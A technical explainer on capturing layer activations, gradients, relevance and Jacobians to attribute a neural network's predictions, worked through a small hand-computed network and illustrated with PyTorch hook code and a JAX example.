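# Recording layer activations and gradients during backpropagation to show what drove a neural network's prediction

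## How a prediction and its gradients pass through the layers

Researchers record a trained neural network's activations and gradients to study why it made a particular prediction. Each layer of the network does a fairly simple calculation on the numbers that reach it and passes the result on. The numbers a layer outputs for one input are its activations. They show how strongly each internal unit responded, but a strong response may have had no bearing on the prediction. Researchers therefore also record gradients, which measure how much a chosen output would change if an activation changed slightly. They turn these recordings into heatmaps over images, scores for internal parts, graphs or lists of words.

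The forward pass is the computation from input to output, layer by layer. Each layer combines its inputs using weights, which are numbers set during training. In a classifier, the last layer produces logits, one raw score per class. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. During the forward pass, the software framework records the operations in a computation graph. PyTorch, a widely used framework, rebuilds this graph from scratch on every run, according to the *Autograd mechanics* page of its documentation. A gradient is therefore specific to one input and the operations performed on it.

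The backward pass, or backpropagation, starts from a chosen output and follows the graph in reverse, applying the chain rule of calculus. Along a single route, the output's sensitivity to an earlier quantity is the product of the sensitivities at each step. If several routes connect the two, their products are added. At a given layer, the result is the layer gradient, the derivative of the chosen output score with respect to that layer's activations. To record these values, people attach hooks, which are functions that the framework calls when the computation reaches a chosen layer.

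The forward pass computes the activations, and the backward pass then reuses some of them to compute gradients. The common phrase "capturing activations during backpropagation" obscures this order. The textbook chapter *Forward Propagation, Backward Propagation, and Computational Graphs* explains that, because of this reuse, the framework has to hold the intermediate values in memory until the backward pass ends, so training needs significantly more memory than plain prediction. Someone who wants only the activations can skip the backward pass.

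### A three-unit network by hand

Take a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output, and give it the input x = (1, 2). Each hidden unit first computes a sum or difference, its pre-activation:

- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ = 3
- z₂ = x₂ − x₁ = 1
- z₃ = x₁ − x₂ = −1

Each unit then applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The activations are a = (3, 1, 0). The forward pass ends with the output y = 2a₁ − a₂ + 4a₃ = 6 − 1 + 0 = 5.

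The backward pass starts at y. One step back, the layer gradient is just the list of coefficients in the output formula, (2, −1, 4). If a₃ were to rise by 0.1, y would rise by 0.4, and this holds even though a₃ is currently zero. The next step back goes through the ReLU, whose slope is 1 where the pre-activation was positive and 0 where it was negative. The gradient passes units 1 and 2 unchanged and stops at unit 3, which leaves (2, −1, 0). (At exactly zero ReLU has no single slope; PyTorch has a general rule for such points, and here it gives 0.)

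| Hidden unit | Pre-activation | Activation | Layer gradient | Gradient behind the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: x₁ + x₂ | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2: x₂ − x₁ | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3: x₁ − x₂ | −1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Each input connects to the output through all three units, so its gradient is the sum of three terms, one for each unit. For x₁, the sum is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) + 0 × 1 = 3. For x₂, it is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1. The input gradient is therefore (3, 1).

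Raising x₁ from 1 to 1.1 changes the activations to (3.1, 0.9, 0) and y to 5.3. The increase of 0.3 equals the gradient, 3, times the step, 0.1. Raising x₁ to 3 switches the second unit off and the third on, so y becomes 14, while the gradient at the original input gives an estimate of 11. Gradients describe how the output changes near one input, and in a network with many ReLUs that neighbourhood can be small.

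Unit 3 has the largest layer gradient in the table but contributed nothing to the output. Unit 1 has the largest activation, but the activation alone doesn't show that the output formula doubles it. Many tools therefore multiply each unit's activation by its gradient.

The example also shows that the backward pass may need little from the forward pass. To get from y back to the inputs, it used only the network's weights and whether each hidden unit's pre-activation was positive. It did not use the activation values 3 and 1, but training would. The derivative of y with respect to the three output coefficients is (3, 1, 0), which are the activations themselves, and an optimiser would use derivatives of this kind to adjust the weights.

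Explaining a prediction doesn't require updating the weights, and doing so would produce a different network from the one that made the prediction. Computing gradients leaves the weights unchanged, because the update is a separate operation that the training code has to call. In an early example, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman took a trained image classifier, used one backward pass to differentiate the score of one class with respect to every pixel, and drew the size of each derivative as a "saliency map".

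Frameworks thus routinely calculate layer gradients as a by-product of the backward pass, but they tend to discard them. PyTorch's *Understanding requires_grad, retain_grad, Leaf, and Non-leaf Tensors* demonstrates this on a network with one ReLU layer. After the backward pass, the weight gradients are available, but the gradient of the pre-activation is "None", even though PyTorch had to calculate it. The user has to ask PyTorch in advance to keep it.

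### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector. The vector at each position is called the residual stream, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its result to it. A layer has two main parts, attention and the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions through several attention heads, each of which computes how much one position should draw on the others. The MLP works on each position separately and is essentially a much larger version of the three-unit network. Normalisation rescales the vector before a part takes it as input, so the effect of any one contribution depends on the size of the whole vector. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, which are the model's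 scores for every token in the vocabulary as the next token. The chain rule applies as before. Because layers add to the residual stream, gradients can flow directly back to every earlier layer, as well as through the layers in between.

### Which output to differentiate

A backward pass starts from a single number. During training, that number is the loss, which for classifiers and language models is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The loss is a poor starting point for explaining a prediction because it requires a correct answer, which may not be known when the model is in use. When the model is wrong, the loss is also computed from the probability of a class that the model did not choose.

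The loss also combines all the classes. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show that its derivative with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target (1 for the correct class, 0 for the rest). Every logit with a non-zero probability therefore contributes to the gradient passed back through the network. In a language model, this includes the entire vocabulary. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) derives the gradient at the output of an attention head, under the simplifying assumption that the head acts on the logits directly. This gradient is the correct token's direction times −(1 − p), where p is that token's probability, plus the direction of every other token weighted by its own probability.

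The factor 1 − p is itself a problem because it shrinks the cross-entropy gradient towards zero as the model grows confident. At p = 0.99, only a hundredth of the signal remains. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) discusses this effect for a different task, tracing predictions to training documents, but the algebra is the same.

The gradient of a single logit avoids these problems because it needs no label, involves no other class and does not shrink as the network grows more confident. Simonyan and colleagues, who were also generating images that maximise a class, chose the logit because a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. When they tried maximising the probability, the images were less distinct.

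Logit gradients can also mislead, however, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if that amount depends on the input, it changes each logit's gradient. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with an image classifier altered by adding a term that depends on one corner of its final pooling layer. The altered classifier makes identical predictions, and heatmaps from its probabilities stay the same, but heatmaps from its logits are badly distorted. Lerma and Lucas note that even without tampering, two training runs could in principle produce networks with matching outputs and very different logit gradients.

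A second class added to the three-unit network has the logit r = 2a₁ − 3a₂, which is 3 for the same input, while the predicted class has y = 5. Unit 1 appears to help the prediction and unit 2 to hurt it if only the gradient of y is considered. But unit 1 raises both logits equally, and unit 2 lowers r by more than it lowers y. The difference y − r therefore has the layer gradient (0, 2, 4), in which unit 1 has no effect and unit 2 favors the predicted class. Both gradients are correct, but the gradient of y shows what raised the predicted class's score, while the gradient of y − r shows what put that class ahead of the other.

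Probabilities behave like the difference. In the two-class case the gradient of the winning probability is p(1 − p) times (0, 2, 4), or about (0, 0.21, 0.42). Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves the general version for Grad-CAM, a method that makes heatmaps by weighting a layer's activation maps with their averaged gradients. If H(c) is the heatmap from the logit of class c, the heatmap from its probability is

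p(c) × Σ p(k) × [H(c) − H(k)], summed over all other classes k.

The subtraction removes whatever the classes share. In Cai's example, a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, the logit heatmap for "tiger cat" wrongly highlights the dog, while the probability heatmap does not. But on a picture that the network labels "axolotl" with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, the probability heatmap vanishes because all the other p(k) are practically zero, while the logit heatmap still highlights the animal. To fix this, Cai differentiates the sum of the logit and the log-probability.

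For image models, it remains unsettled whether gradients of probabilities or of logits work better in practice. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, except for methods such as Grad-CAM that suffer from vanishing gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports nearly the opposite. Grad-CAM and its relatives did better on probabilities, while methods that add up gradients over a path of inputs did better on logits.

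Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how much this choice matters for language models by scoring the prompt tokens of 120 short questions three times, changing only whether the explained quantity was the sampled token's logit, log-probability or probability. The rankings agreed only moderately, with rank correlations of 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability.

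That lowest figure reflects the method, Integrated Gradients, which sums gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, with a different p at every step. At any single input, the gradient of a probability is p times the gradient of its logarithm, so switching between the two cannot change the ranking. Lerma and Lucas saw the same pattern in images, where the switch barely affected Grad-CAM but did affect a path-based variant. So Nguyen's numbers, which come from one model and one method, probably overstate the effect for someone who records a single backward pass and is choosing between those two scores. They are more relevant to choosing between either score and the logit, whose gradient also differs in direction.

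A language model also makes a separate prediction at every position, so choosing an output to explain includes choosing a token. When Nguyen explained individual tokens of the answers, the tokens that the model had already generated received 29 per cent of the total attribution and the question 25 per cent. These figures fairly describe what helped to predict the next token, but they don't show that the prompt had little influence on the answer.

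When two candidate tokens compete, the difference between their logits is usually the best number to start from. Any amount common to all logits cancels, which removes the weakness described above. The logit difference also keeps the link to training. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) shows that the difference between two tokens' cross-entropy losses equals the difference between their logits with the sign reversed, because the softmax denominator cancels. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) provides some empirical support, finding that the logit difference was generally the best of three objectives for training a learned attribution method, though training such a method is not the same as taking a plain gradient.

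Some tasks have no single alternative answer to compare with the prediction. If a sentence calls for any year later than a given one, for example, dozens of two-digit tokens are correct. For such tasks, *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses the total probability of the correct tokens minus that of the incorrect ones, a number between −1 and 1. When no natural alternative exists at all, the logit of the predicted class or token is the sensible default, as long as whoever publishes the picture states which number it explains.

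## The quantities that can be captured at a layer

A recording at one layer can hold several quantities, and the units rank differently depending on the quantity. In the three-unit network, unit 1 has the largest activation, but the inactive unit 3 has the largest gradient. Two correct heatmaps of the same prediction can therefore differ, so a reader needs to know which quantity each one shows.

### Activations and layer gradients

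A recording of activations has the same shape as the layer's output. A fully connected layer with n units gives n numbers. A convolutional layer in an image model gives one grid of numbers per channel. A transformer layer gives a vector of width d for each of T tokens, or T × d numbers. For the three hidden units, the recording is a = (3, 1, 0) whichever output one wants to explain, because the forward pass does not depend on that choice.

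The layer gradient, g = ∂y/∂a, has the same shape as a, with one entry for each activation. In the example, g is (2, −1, 4), so unit 3 has the largest gradient.

The gradient also depends on whether it is recorded before or after the ReLU, which many programs treat as a separate layer from the weighted sum. Before the ReLU, the gradient is (2, −1, 0), so unit 3 ranks last by magnitude.

One backward pass computes the layer gradient of every layer it goes through. PyTorch's *Visualizing Gradients* uses this to compare two small networks, one with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values across a batch of inputs, and one without. It plots the mean absolute gradient at each layer against depth. Without batch normalisation, the gradients in the intermediate layers quickly fall to zero. The plot is useful for checking training, because a layer that receives almost no gradient learns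 almost nothing. It is poor evidence of which layers mattered to a prediction, because the size of a gradient depends on the scale of the activations.

To see the problem of scale, suppose we multiply both incoming weights of unit 1 in the example by ten and divide its coefficient in the output formula by ten. The network still computes the same y for every input, but unit 1 now has an activation of 30 and a gradient of 0.2. The unit would seem ten times as important as before if judged by its activation and a tenth as important if judged by its gradient, but the product of the two is still 6.

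### Gradient times activation

The product cᵢ = aᵢ × gᵢ estimates how much the score would fall if unit i were set to zero. This would change the unit's activation by −aᵢ, and so change the score by about −aᵢgᵢ. In the example, the products are (3 × 2, 1 × (−1), 0 × 4) = (6, −1, 0). By this estimate, unit 1 contributes the most to the score, unit 2 lowers it, and unit 3 contributes nothing.

The estimate is exact here because y is a weighted sum of the three activations. Setting unit 1 to zero lowers y by 6, to −1.

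The product, like the gradient, depends on which output is chosen. For the difference between the two logits, y − r, the layer gradient was (0, 2, 4), so the products are (0, 2, 0) and unit 2 gets all the credit. The product also assumes a baseline of zero, a value the unit may rarely take. With another baseline a′, the estimate becomes gᵢ × (aᵢ − a′ᵢ).

#### When the products add up to the score

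The three products sum to 6 − 1 + 0 = 5, which equals y. The same happens at the input, where the gradient (3, 1) times the input (1, 2) gives 3 + 2 = 5. This is useful in a picture because every part of the score is assigned to some unit, but whether the products sum to the score depends on how the network is built.

Take any network made only of weighted sums and ReLUs, with no biases (constants added to a sum). Doubling the layer's activations doubles every later sum and switches no ReLU on or off, so the output doubles as well. If F is the function that the rest of the network computes from activations a, then F(t × a) = t × F(a) for every positive t. Differentiating both sides with respect to t and setting t = 1 gives

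Σ aᵢ × ∂F/∂aᵢ = F(a),

which says that the products sum to the output. Max pooling and average pooling, which shrink the grids in an image model, preserve the property.

With biases, the products may no longer sum to the output. If unit 1 had a bias of 1, its activation would be 4 and y would be 7. The products at the hidden layer would sum to 7 (8 − 1 + 0), but those at the input would still sum to 5. The missing 2 is the bias multiplied by its own gradient, which isn't part of any input's product. Only biases between the recording point and the output cause this gap, so recording further back tends to leave out more of them.

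Curved functions cause a larger mismatch between the sum of the products and the output. Suppose the example network ends in a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output becomes 0.993, but the sigmoid's slope there is only 0.0066, so the products sum to just 0.033. A unit can be responsible for nearly all of a confident prediction and still get a tiny score, because a small change to it would barely change the output.

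Normalisation, which every standard transformer uses, can make the products of activations and their gradients sum to zero. For example, if a layer's activations are (3, 4) and the output is the first activation divided by the vector's length, 5, then the output is 0.6. Its gradient with respect to the activations is (0.128, −0.096), so the products are 0.384 and −0.384. They sum to zero because scaling the whole vector up or down doesn't change the output.

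The same applies to the last residual stream of a transformer. Only a normalisation and the unembedding matrix separate it from the logits, so the products sum to almost exactly zero, whatever the logit is. Some tools avoid this by treating the divisor as a constant in the backward pass. Holding the 5 fixed gives products of 0.6 and 0, which sum to the output. Further back in a transformer, attention multiplies vectors by weights computed from the same residual stream, so the sum need not match the logit.

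Checking the sum takes very little computation, and a large gap suggests that biases or curvature matter. A perfect match is only weak evidence that the individual scores are right. At the input of the original example, the products are 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, and they sum to 5, the value of y. Setting x₁ to zero lowers y by 3, which matches its product. But setting x₂ to zero turns the second unit off and the third on, so y rises from 5 to 6 instead of falling by 2, and the product for x₂ has the wrong sign.

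### Weight gradients

A weight gradient measures how much the output would change if a weight changed slightly. It has the same shape as the weight matrix, with one entry for each connection between an input and a unit.

The formula follows from the chain rule. Unit i computes zᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼxⱼ, summed over the inputs j. The weight wᵢⱼ affects the output only through zᵢ, and zᵢ changes by xⱼ for each unit of change in the weight. If δᵢ is the derivative of the output with respect to zᵢ, then

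∂y/∂wᵢⱼ = δᵢ × xⱼ.

The vector δ is the backward signal, the gradient just behind the ReLU. The full matrix contains every product of an entry of δ with an entry of x, which mathematicians call an outer product. For δ = (2, −1, 0) and x = (1, 2) it is:

| | Weight from x₁ | Weight from x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Unit 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0 |

We can check one entry by raising the weight between x₂ and unit 1 from 1 to 1.1. The unit's activation becomes 3.2 and y becomes 5.4. The rise in y is 0.4, which is 4 times the 0.1 increase in the weight.

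Every row is a multiple of the input (1, 2). The matrix has six entries but holds only the information in the two vectors that produced it. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) extends this to language models, where a prompt of n tokens sends n vectors through the same weights. The gradient of the weight matrix is the sum of n outer products, one for each token, so its rank, the number of independent rows, is at most n.

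An MLP matrix in a transformer typically measures d by 4d, so its gradient has four million entries for d = 1,000. For a ten-token prompt, that gradient can be built from ten pairs of vectors, which hold 50,000 numbers in total. Each pair consists of one token's input to the layer and its backward signal, so the pairs also show which token each part of the gradient came from, while the matrix sums the parts together. Katz and colleagues work with the vectors for this reason, and translate them into words. Someone who has recorded the vectors can always rebuild the weight gradient, but can't in general recover each token's part from the weight gradient alone.

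For a single input, the backward signal δ can be read from the bias gradient. Adding a bias to zᵢ changes zᵢ by exactly that amount, so the two gradients are equal. In the small network from PyTorch's tutorial on retained gradients, the pre-activation gradient and the bias gradient are both (3, 3), and PyTorch stores the bias gradient by default. With several tokens or examples, the bias gradient is the sum of their signals.

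The weight gradient explains a prediction only indirectly. It shows which connections training would have to adjust to raise or lower the score. A connection can have a large weight gradient even if its current weight is zero and it therefore contributed nothing to the output.

### Relevance

Relevance is a unit's share of the output score, passed backward through the network by a method's own rule instead of the derivative. A layer's relevance values have the same shape as its activations. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the whole score at the output, here 5, and divides it among the units of the previous layer. It then divides each unit's share among the units of the layer before that, and continues until it reaches the input.

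Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, give the standard rule for a weighted sum. Unit j, whose sum is zⱼ, hands back its relevance Rⱼ in proportion to what each unit i put into that sum:

Rᵢ = Σ [aᵢwⱼᵢ / (zⱼ + ε)] × Rⱼ, summed over the units j that i feeds into.

The small number ε prevents division by zero, and the rule omits biases. In the example, the contributions to the output are 6, −1 and 0, so with a negligible ε the relevances are (6, −1, 0), the same as gradient times activation.

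Other rules divide the same total differently. When two numbers are added, Lee and colleagues divide the relevance in proportion to their absolute values. If we treat the output as the sum of 6 and −1, unit 1 receives 4.29 and unit 2 receives 0.71. The total is still 5, but unit 2 now appears to support the prediction. A relevance score therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule produced it.

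A file of recordings may not show whether it holds gradients or relevance. Zennit, a PyTorch library for LRP, applies its rules through PyTorch's ordinary gradient computation. According to Zennit's *Getting Intermediate Relevance*, a user can keep a layer's relevance in the same `.grad` field that normally holds its gradient.

### Jacobians and vector-Jacobian products

The quantities so far explain one chosen number. The Jacobian covers all the outputs at once. It is the matrix J with entries ∂yₖ/∂aᵢ, one row for each output and one column for each activation. With the second logit r = 2a₁ − 3a₂ included, the Jacobian from the three hidden units to the two logits has these rows:

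- for y: (2, −1, 4)
- for r: (2, −3, 0)

A backward pass produces a single vector at the layer, vᵀJ, rather than the full Jacobian matrix J. This vector-Jacobian product is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, where v holds one weight for each output. The pass starts with v and works backward, multiplying the current vector by the derivatives of one operation at a time. Starting from v = (1, 0) gives the row for y, and v = (0, 1) gives the row for r. Starting from v = (1, −1) gives (0, 2, 4), the gradient of the logit difference.

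Katz and colleagues describe the vectors that travel back in this way as the hidden states of the backward pass. Every layer gradient is a vector-Jacobian product, and so is the δ in the weight gradient. Carrying only a vector saves computation, since multiplying a vector by a matrix takes far less arithmetic than multiplying two large matrices. However, the result has only as many numbers as the layer has activations. In the example, one pass gives three numbers and the Jacobian has six entries, so recovering both rows takes two passes.

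A full Jacobian generally needs one backward pass per output coordinate. The documentation of JAX, Google's framework for numerical computing, describes this as building the matrix one row at a time. JAX also has a forward mode, which carries a small change in the activations towards the output and builds the matrix one column at a time. Which method takes less computation depends on the shape of the matrix. The Jacobian in the example has two rows and three columns, so it needs two backward passes or three forward ones.

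In a language model whose residual stream is 4,000 numbers wide, the Jacobian between two layers' residual streams for a single token position has 16 million entries and takes 4,000 backward passes to compute. A Jacobian to the logits takes one pass for every token in the vocabulary. PyTorch's *Jacobians, Hessians, hvp, vhp, and more* warns that Jacobians are difficult to compute efficiently with the ordinary gradient calls and recommends a separate set of functions.

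Most explanations don't need the whole matrix. For a specific question, such as why the model preferred one token to another, one can encode the question in v and run one pass. The full matrix is worth computing when the question concerns everything a layer could influence. The Jacobian lens, used to interpret activations as words, uses Jacobians averaged over many inputs.

### What the framework keeps

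For the backward pass, the framework saves only the values each operation needs to compute its derivative. These values differ between operations, so a layer's activations may not be among them.

The derivative of x² is 2x, so PyTorch saves the input x. The exponential function is its own derivative, so PyTorch saves the result. For a product a × b, the derivative with respect to each factor is the other factor, so PyTorch saves both, as PyTorch's *Hooks for autograd saved tensors* demonstrates. PyTorch saves neither term of a sum a + b, because the derivative with respect to each is always 1.

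Dividing the relevance of a sum a + b between its terms requires the values of a and b, although computing the sum's gradient does not. Lee and colleagues found that these values were no longer available during the backward pass. Their program, DynamicLRP, recomputes them from an earlier value in the graph that the framework did save.

This gap is a problem in transformers, where each layer adds its result to the residual stream. These additions combine the contributions of different parts of the model, but the addition operation saves neither the old stream nor the new contribution. Another operation may save one of them for its own derivative, but this isn't guaranteed, so it is safer to copy the activations during the forward pass.

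The graph holds references to the values it saves, not copies, and these references stop the framework from freeing values it would otherwise discard. PyTorch's tutorial squares a number three times in a row. The input and the final result stay in memory either way, but the two intermediate results stay only when gradients are tracked.

The saved values can take up a lot of memory. The tutorial gives an example in which ResNet-152, a deep image classifier, processes 256 images at once. Moving the saved values from the graphics card to ordinary memory cut the card's memory use from 48 GB to 5 GB but made the run six times slower. Explaining one image takes much less memory, because the memory used by saved activations grows with the number of images.

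PyTorch also drops intermediate gradients by default to save memory, according to an answer in the PyTorch forum thread *Why cant I see .grad of an intermediate variable?*. Anyone who doesn't request them in advance has to run the forward pass again, because PyTorch releases the saved values once the backward pass ends.

Repeated backward passes over the same graph, such as those for a Jacobian, fail after the first unless the user tells PyTorch to retain the graph. PyTorch also adds new weight gradients to the ones already stored, so a user who does not clear them between passes gets a running total instead of the latest result.

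The table gives each quantity for a layer with n units, m inputs and k outputs to explain. The example values are for the hidden layer of the three-unit network.

| Quantity | Formula | Shape | Question it answers | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | a | n | How strongly did each unit respond? | (3, 1, 0) |
| Layer gradient | g = ∂y/∂a | n | How would the score change if the activation changed slightly? | (2, −1, 4) |
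| Gradient times activation | aᵢ × gᵢ | n | Roughly how much of the score would go if the unit were zero? | (6, −1, 0) |
| Weight gradient | δᵢ × xⱼ | n × m | How would the score change if a weight changed slightly? | Rows (2, 4), (−1, −2), (0, 0) |
| Relevance | Rᵢ = Σ [aᵢwⱼᵢ / (zⱼ + ε)] × Rⱼ, or another rule | n | What share of the score does the rule assign to each unit? | (6, −1, 0) under this rule |
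| Jacobian | ∂yₖ/∂aᵢ | k × n | How would every output respond to every unit? | Rows (2, −1, 4), (2, −3, 0) |

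## How to attach hooks and record both passes

The hooks have to be in place before you run the model on an input. You then start the backward pass from one logit, copy the results and remove the hooks. Noticing a wrong recording is harder, because a misplaced hook often gives plausible numbers and no error message.

### Recording a layer in PyTorch

PyTorch builds a network out of modules, objects that each hold a computation and any weights it uses. With the second class included, the three-unit network has three modules, which compute the weighted sums, the ReLU and the two logits.

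```python
import torch
from torch import nn

model = nn.Sequential(
    nn.Linear(2, 3, bias=False), nn.ReLU(), nn.Linear(3, 2, bias=False))
with torch.no_grad():
    model[0].weight.copy_(torch.tensor([[1., 1.], [-1., 1.], [1., -1.]]))
    model[2].weight.copy_(torch.tensor([[2., -1., 4.], [2., -3., 0.]]))
x = torch.tensor([[1., 2.]])
```

The next block records the ReLU's activations and their gradient. PyTorch calls `forward_hook` as soon as the ReLU has produced its output. The function copies the output and attaches a second hook to the original, which PyTorch calls during the backward pass when it has computed the output's gradient.

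```python
record = {}

def recorder(name):
    def forward_hook(module, args, output):
        record[name] = {"activation": output.detach().clone()}
        def gradient_hook(grad):
            record[name]["gradient"] = grad.detach().clone()
        output.register_hook(gradient_hook)
    return forward_hook

model.eval()
handle = model[1].register_forward_hook(recorder("relu"))
try:
    logits = model(x)
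    logits[0, 0].backward()
finally:
    handle.remove()

print(record["relu"])
```

The printed activations are (3, 1, 0) and the gradient is (2, −1, 4), the same as in the calculation by hand.

#### Choosing the modules

`model.named_modules()` lists the name of every module in a network, but similar names can refer to different quantities. In the Kempner Institute's *Extract activations for interpretability*, a guide to the Harvard institute's toolkit for training language models, `layers.5.mlp` is the output of one MLP before the model adds it to the residual stream, while `layers.5` is the stream after the whole layer. The activations at these two points differ, but the gradients are identical because addition passes the gradient back unchanged. Gradient times activation therefore gives the MLP's own contribution at `layers.5.mlp` and the entire stream's contribution at `layers.5`.

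Some steps have no module to attach a hook to. One example network in PyTorch's *Modules* (2026) applies ReLU as a plain function between two layers. A hook on the first layer records the values before the ReLU. A forward pre-hook on the second layer can record the values after it, because PyTorch calls that hook with the layer's input just before the layer runs. If a network uses a single ReLU module in several places, the module's hook runs once per use, and a dictionary like the one above keeps only the last result.

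#### Setting the mode

`model.eval()` puts the network in evaluation mode, which switches off dropout (the random zeroing of units during training) and makes batch normalisation use stored averages instead of those of the current batch. Gradients stay on in this mode. `torch.no_grad()` and `torch.inference_mode()` switch them off by stopping PyTorch from building the computation graph. Using either one saves memory when only activations are needed, but the gradient hook has to be left out, because the code above would stop with an error at `register_hook`.

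Evaluation mode also lets you explain a whole batch at once. The examples no longer affect one another, so `logits[:, 0].sum().backward()` gives each example the gradient of its own logit. In training mode, batch normalisation makes each example's logits depend on the rest of the batch, so each recorded gradient would also include the example's effect on the other examples' logits.

#### Running the two passes

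Calling a module runs its hooks before and after its `forward` method, according to *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, a note on PyTorch's developer forum. Code that calls `forward` directly therefore skips the hooks on that module.

For a language model, the logits have one row per position, so comparing tokens i and j as the next word would start from `logits[0, -1, i] - logits[0, -1, j]`. The call to `backward()` also computes gradients for every weight, which aren't needed to explain the prediction. In a model with seven billion weights at two bytes each, those gradients take up 14 GB.

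To avoid this, one can freeze the weights with `model.requires_grad_(False)`. But PyTorch records an operation only if at least one of its inputs requires a gradient, so with frozen weights and an ordinary input it builds no graph. For an image model, calling `x.requires_grad_(True)` before the forward pass solves this. A language model's inputs are integer token numbers, which can't have gradients, so a forward hook can instead make the same call on the output of the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors.

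#### Copying the results and removing the hooks

In the code, `detach()` separates the recorded values from the graph and `clone()` gives them their own memory. Storing the original output tensor instead can keep the graph in memory long after it is needed. The `finally` clause removes the hook even if the model fails halfway.

### Ways to catch the gradient

PyTorch offers several ways to get at a layer gradient. The table compares them for the ReLU of the example.

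| Method | Result in the example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hook on the output tensor, `register_hook` | (2, −1, 4) | The user must attach it again on every forward pass |
| `retain_grad()` on the output tensor | (2, −1, 4), in the tensor's `.grad` field | The user must keep the original tensor |
| Full module hook, `register_full_backward_hook` | `grad_output` (2, −1, 4) and `grad_input` (2, −1, 0) | It conflicts with in-place operations |
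| Older module hook, `register_backward_hook` | The same two vectors | It can return wrong or missing values for other modules |

#### A hook on the tensor

The tensor hook is the safest default. It receives the total gradient from every later use of the output, which matters for a residual stream because many layers take it as input. A tensor exists for only one forward pass, so the recording code attaches this hook from inside a forward hook. PyTorch's tutorial on plotting gradients takes the same approach and recommends it over `retain_grad()`.

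`retain_grad()` is still a reasonable choice for a quick look. Zennit calls it in a forward hook that stores each layer's output on the module, so the user can later read `module.output.grad`. If a tensor has both a gradient hook and `retain_grad()`, the hook runs first. PyTorch's listed execution order implies that a hook that changes the gradient also changes what `.grad` contains.

A user who still has the layer's original output tensor doesn't need a gradient hook. `torch.autograd.grad(score, output)` returns the layer gradient directly without changing the weights' stored gradients. Tensor hooks still run under this call, but hooks attached to operations in the graph, including full module hooks, may not. A user who combines full module hooks with this call should test that they run.

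#### The full module hook

A full backward hook stays on the module until the user removes it, and provides two gradients on each backward pass. `grad_output` is the gradient with respect to the module's output, and `grad_input` is the gradient with respect to its input. A reply in the forum thread *Register full backward hook vs. register module full backward hook* describes `grad_output` as what the module's backward step receives and `grad_input` as what it produces. For the example's ReLU, these gradients are the last two columns of the table in the hand calculation.

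To collect gradients for a backward hook, PyTorch passes the module's inputs and outputs through an extra operation that leaves their values unchanged. This gives all the input tensors one shared point in the graph and all the output tensors another, and PyTorch collects each set of gradients there. If the module's input requires no gradient, as with the first layer of a network, PyTorch still calls the hook but has no gradient to put in `grad_input`.

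`grad_input` also leaves out any input that the code passes by name, according to PyTorch's documentation for *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_full_backward_hook*. Many transformer implementations pass the residual stream to the attention module by name, so its gradient would be missing there. The documented function saves typing by attaching a hook to every module at once, but it is meant only for debugging and profiling because it affects all the networks in the program.

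#### The older module hook

Code written for early versions of PyTorch often uses `register_backward_hook`. This hook reports the gradients entering and leaving only the last operation that the module performed. According to *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, the result is right for a module that consists of a single operation, such as a convolution, but wrong for others, including the ordinary linear layer. For example, the last operation of a linear layer may take the bias as an input, in which case an entry of `grad_input` is the bias gradient.

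Old code that reads only `grad_output` from a module with one output tensor may still be correct, because the last operation's output is the module's output. Many Grad-CAM scripts do this. PyTorch has kept the old hook for a long time, but *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_backward_hook* marks the global version as deprecated and warns that its behaviour will change.

Replacing the old hook can also cause problems. In the forum thread *Register_full_backward_hook returns None*, a user running PyTorch 1.8.1 switched to the new hook and found that PyTorch never called it. The backward pass finished normally, but the variable meant to hold the gradient kept its placeholder value of 1234. Another participant, on a development build of version 1.9, could not reproduce the problem. Their script printed a total gradient of 0.3220 with the old hook and 0.3470 with the new one, but it created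 a new network with random weights for each, so the difference is not evidence that the hooks behave differently.

PyTorch 2.14, released on 2 September (PyTorch, 2026), added a finer-level hook called `node_creation_hook`, which runs whenever PyTorch adds an operation to the graph. A tool can use it to record which part of the forward pass created each step of the backward pass. PyTorch labels the interface unstable, and recording a layer does not require it.

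### JAX and TensorFlow

Core JAX has no module hooks because it differentiates functions. A function can return its intermediate activations along with its result, but JAX computes gradients only with respect to the function's arguments. The usual solution is to give the function an extra argument, set to zero, and add it to the layer's output. A small change to this argument changes the activation by the same amount, so the gradient with respect to the argument equals the gradient with respect to the activation.

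```python
import jax, jax.numpy as jnp

W = jnp.array([[1., 1.], [-1., 1.], [1., -1.]])
v = jnp.array([2., -1., 4.])

def score(x, probe):
    a = jax.nn.relu(W @ x) + probe
    return v @ a, a

g, a = jax.grad(score, argnums=1, has_aux=True)(
    jnp.array([1., 2.]), jnp.zeros(3))
```

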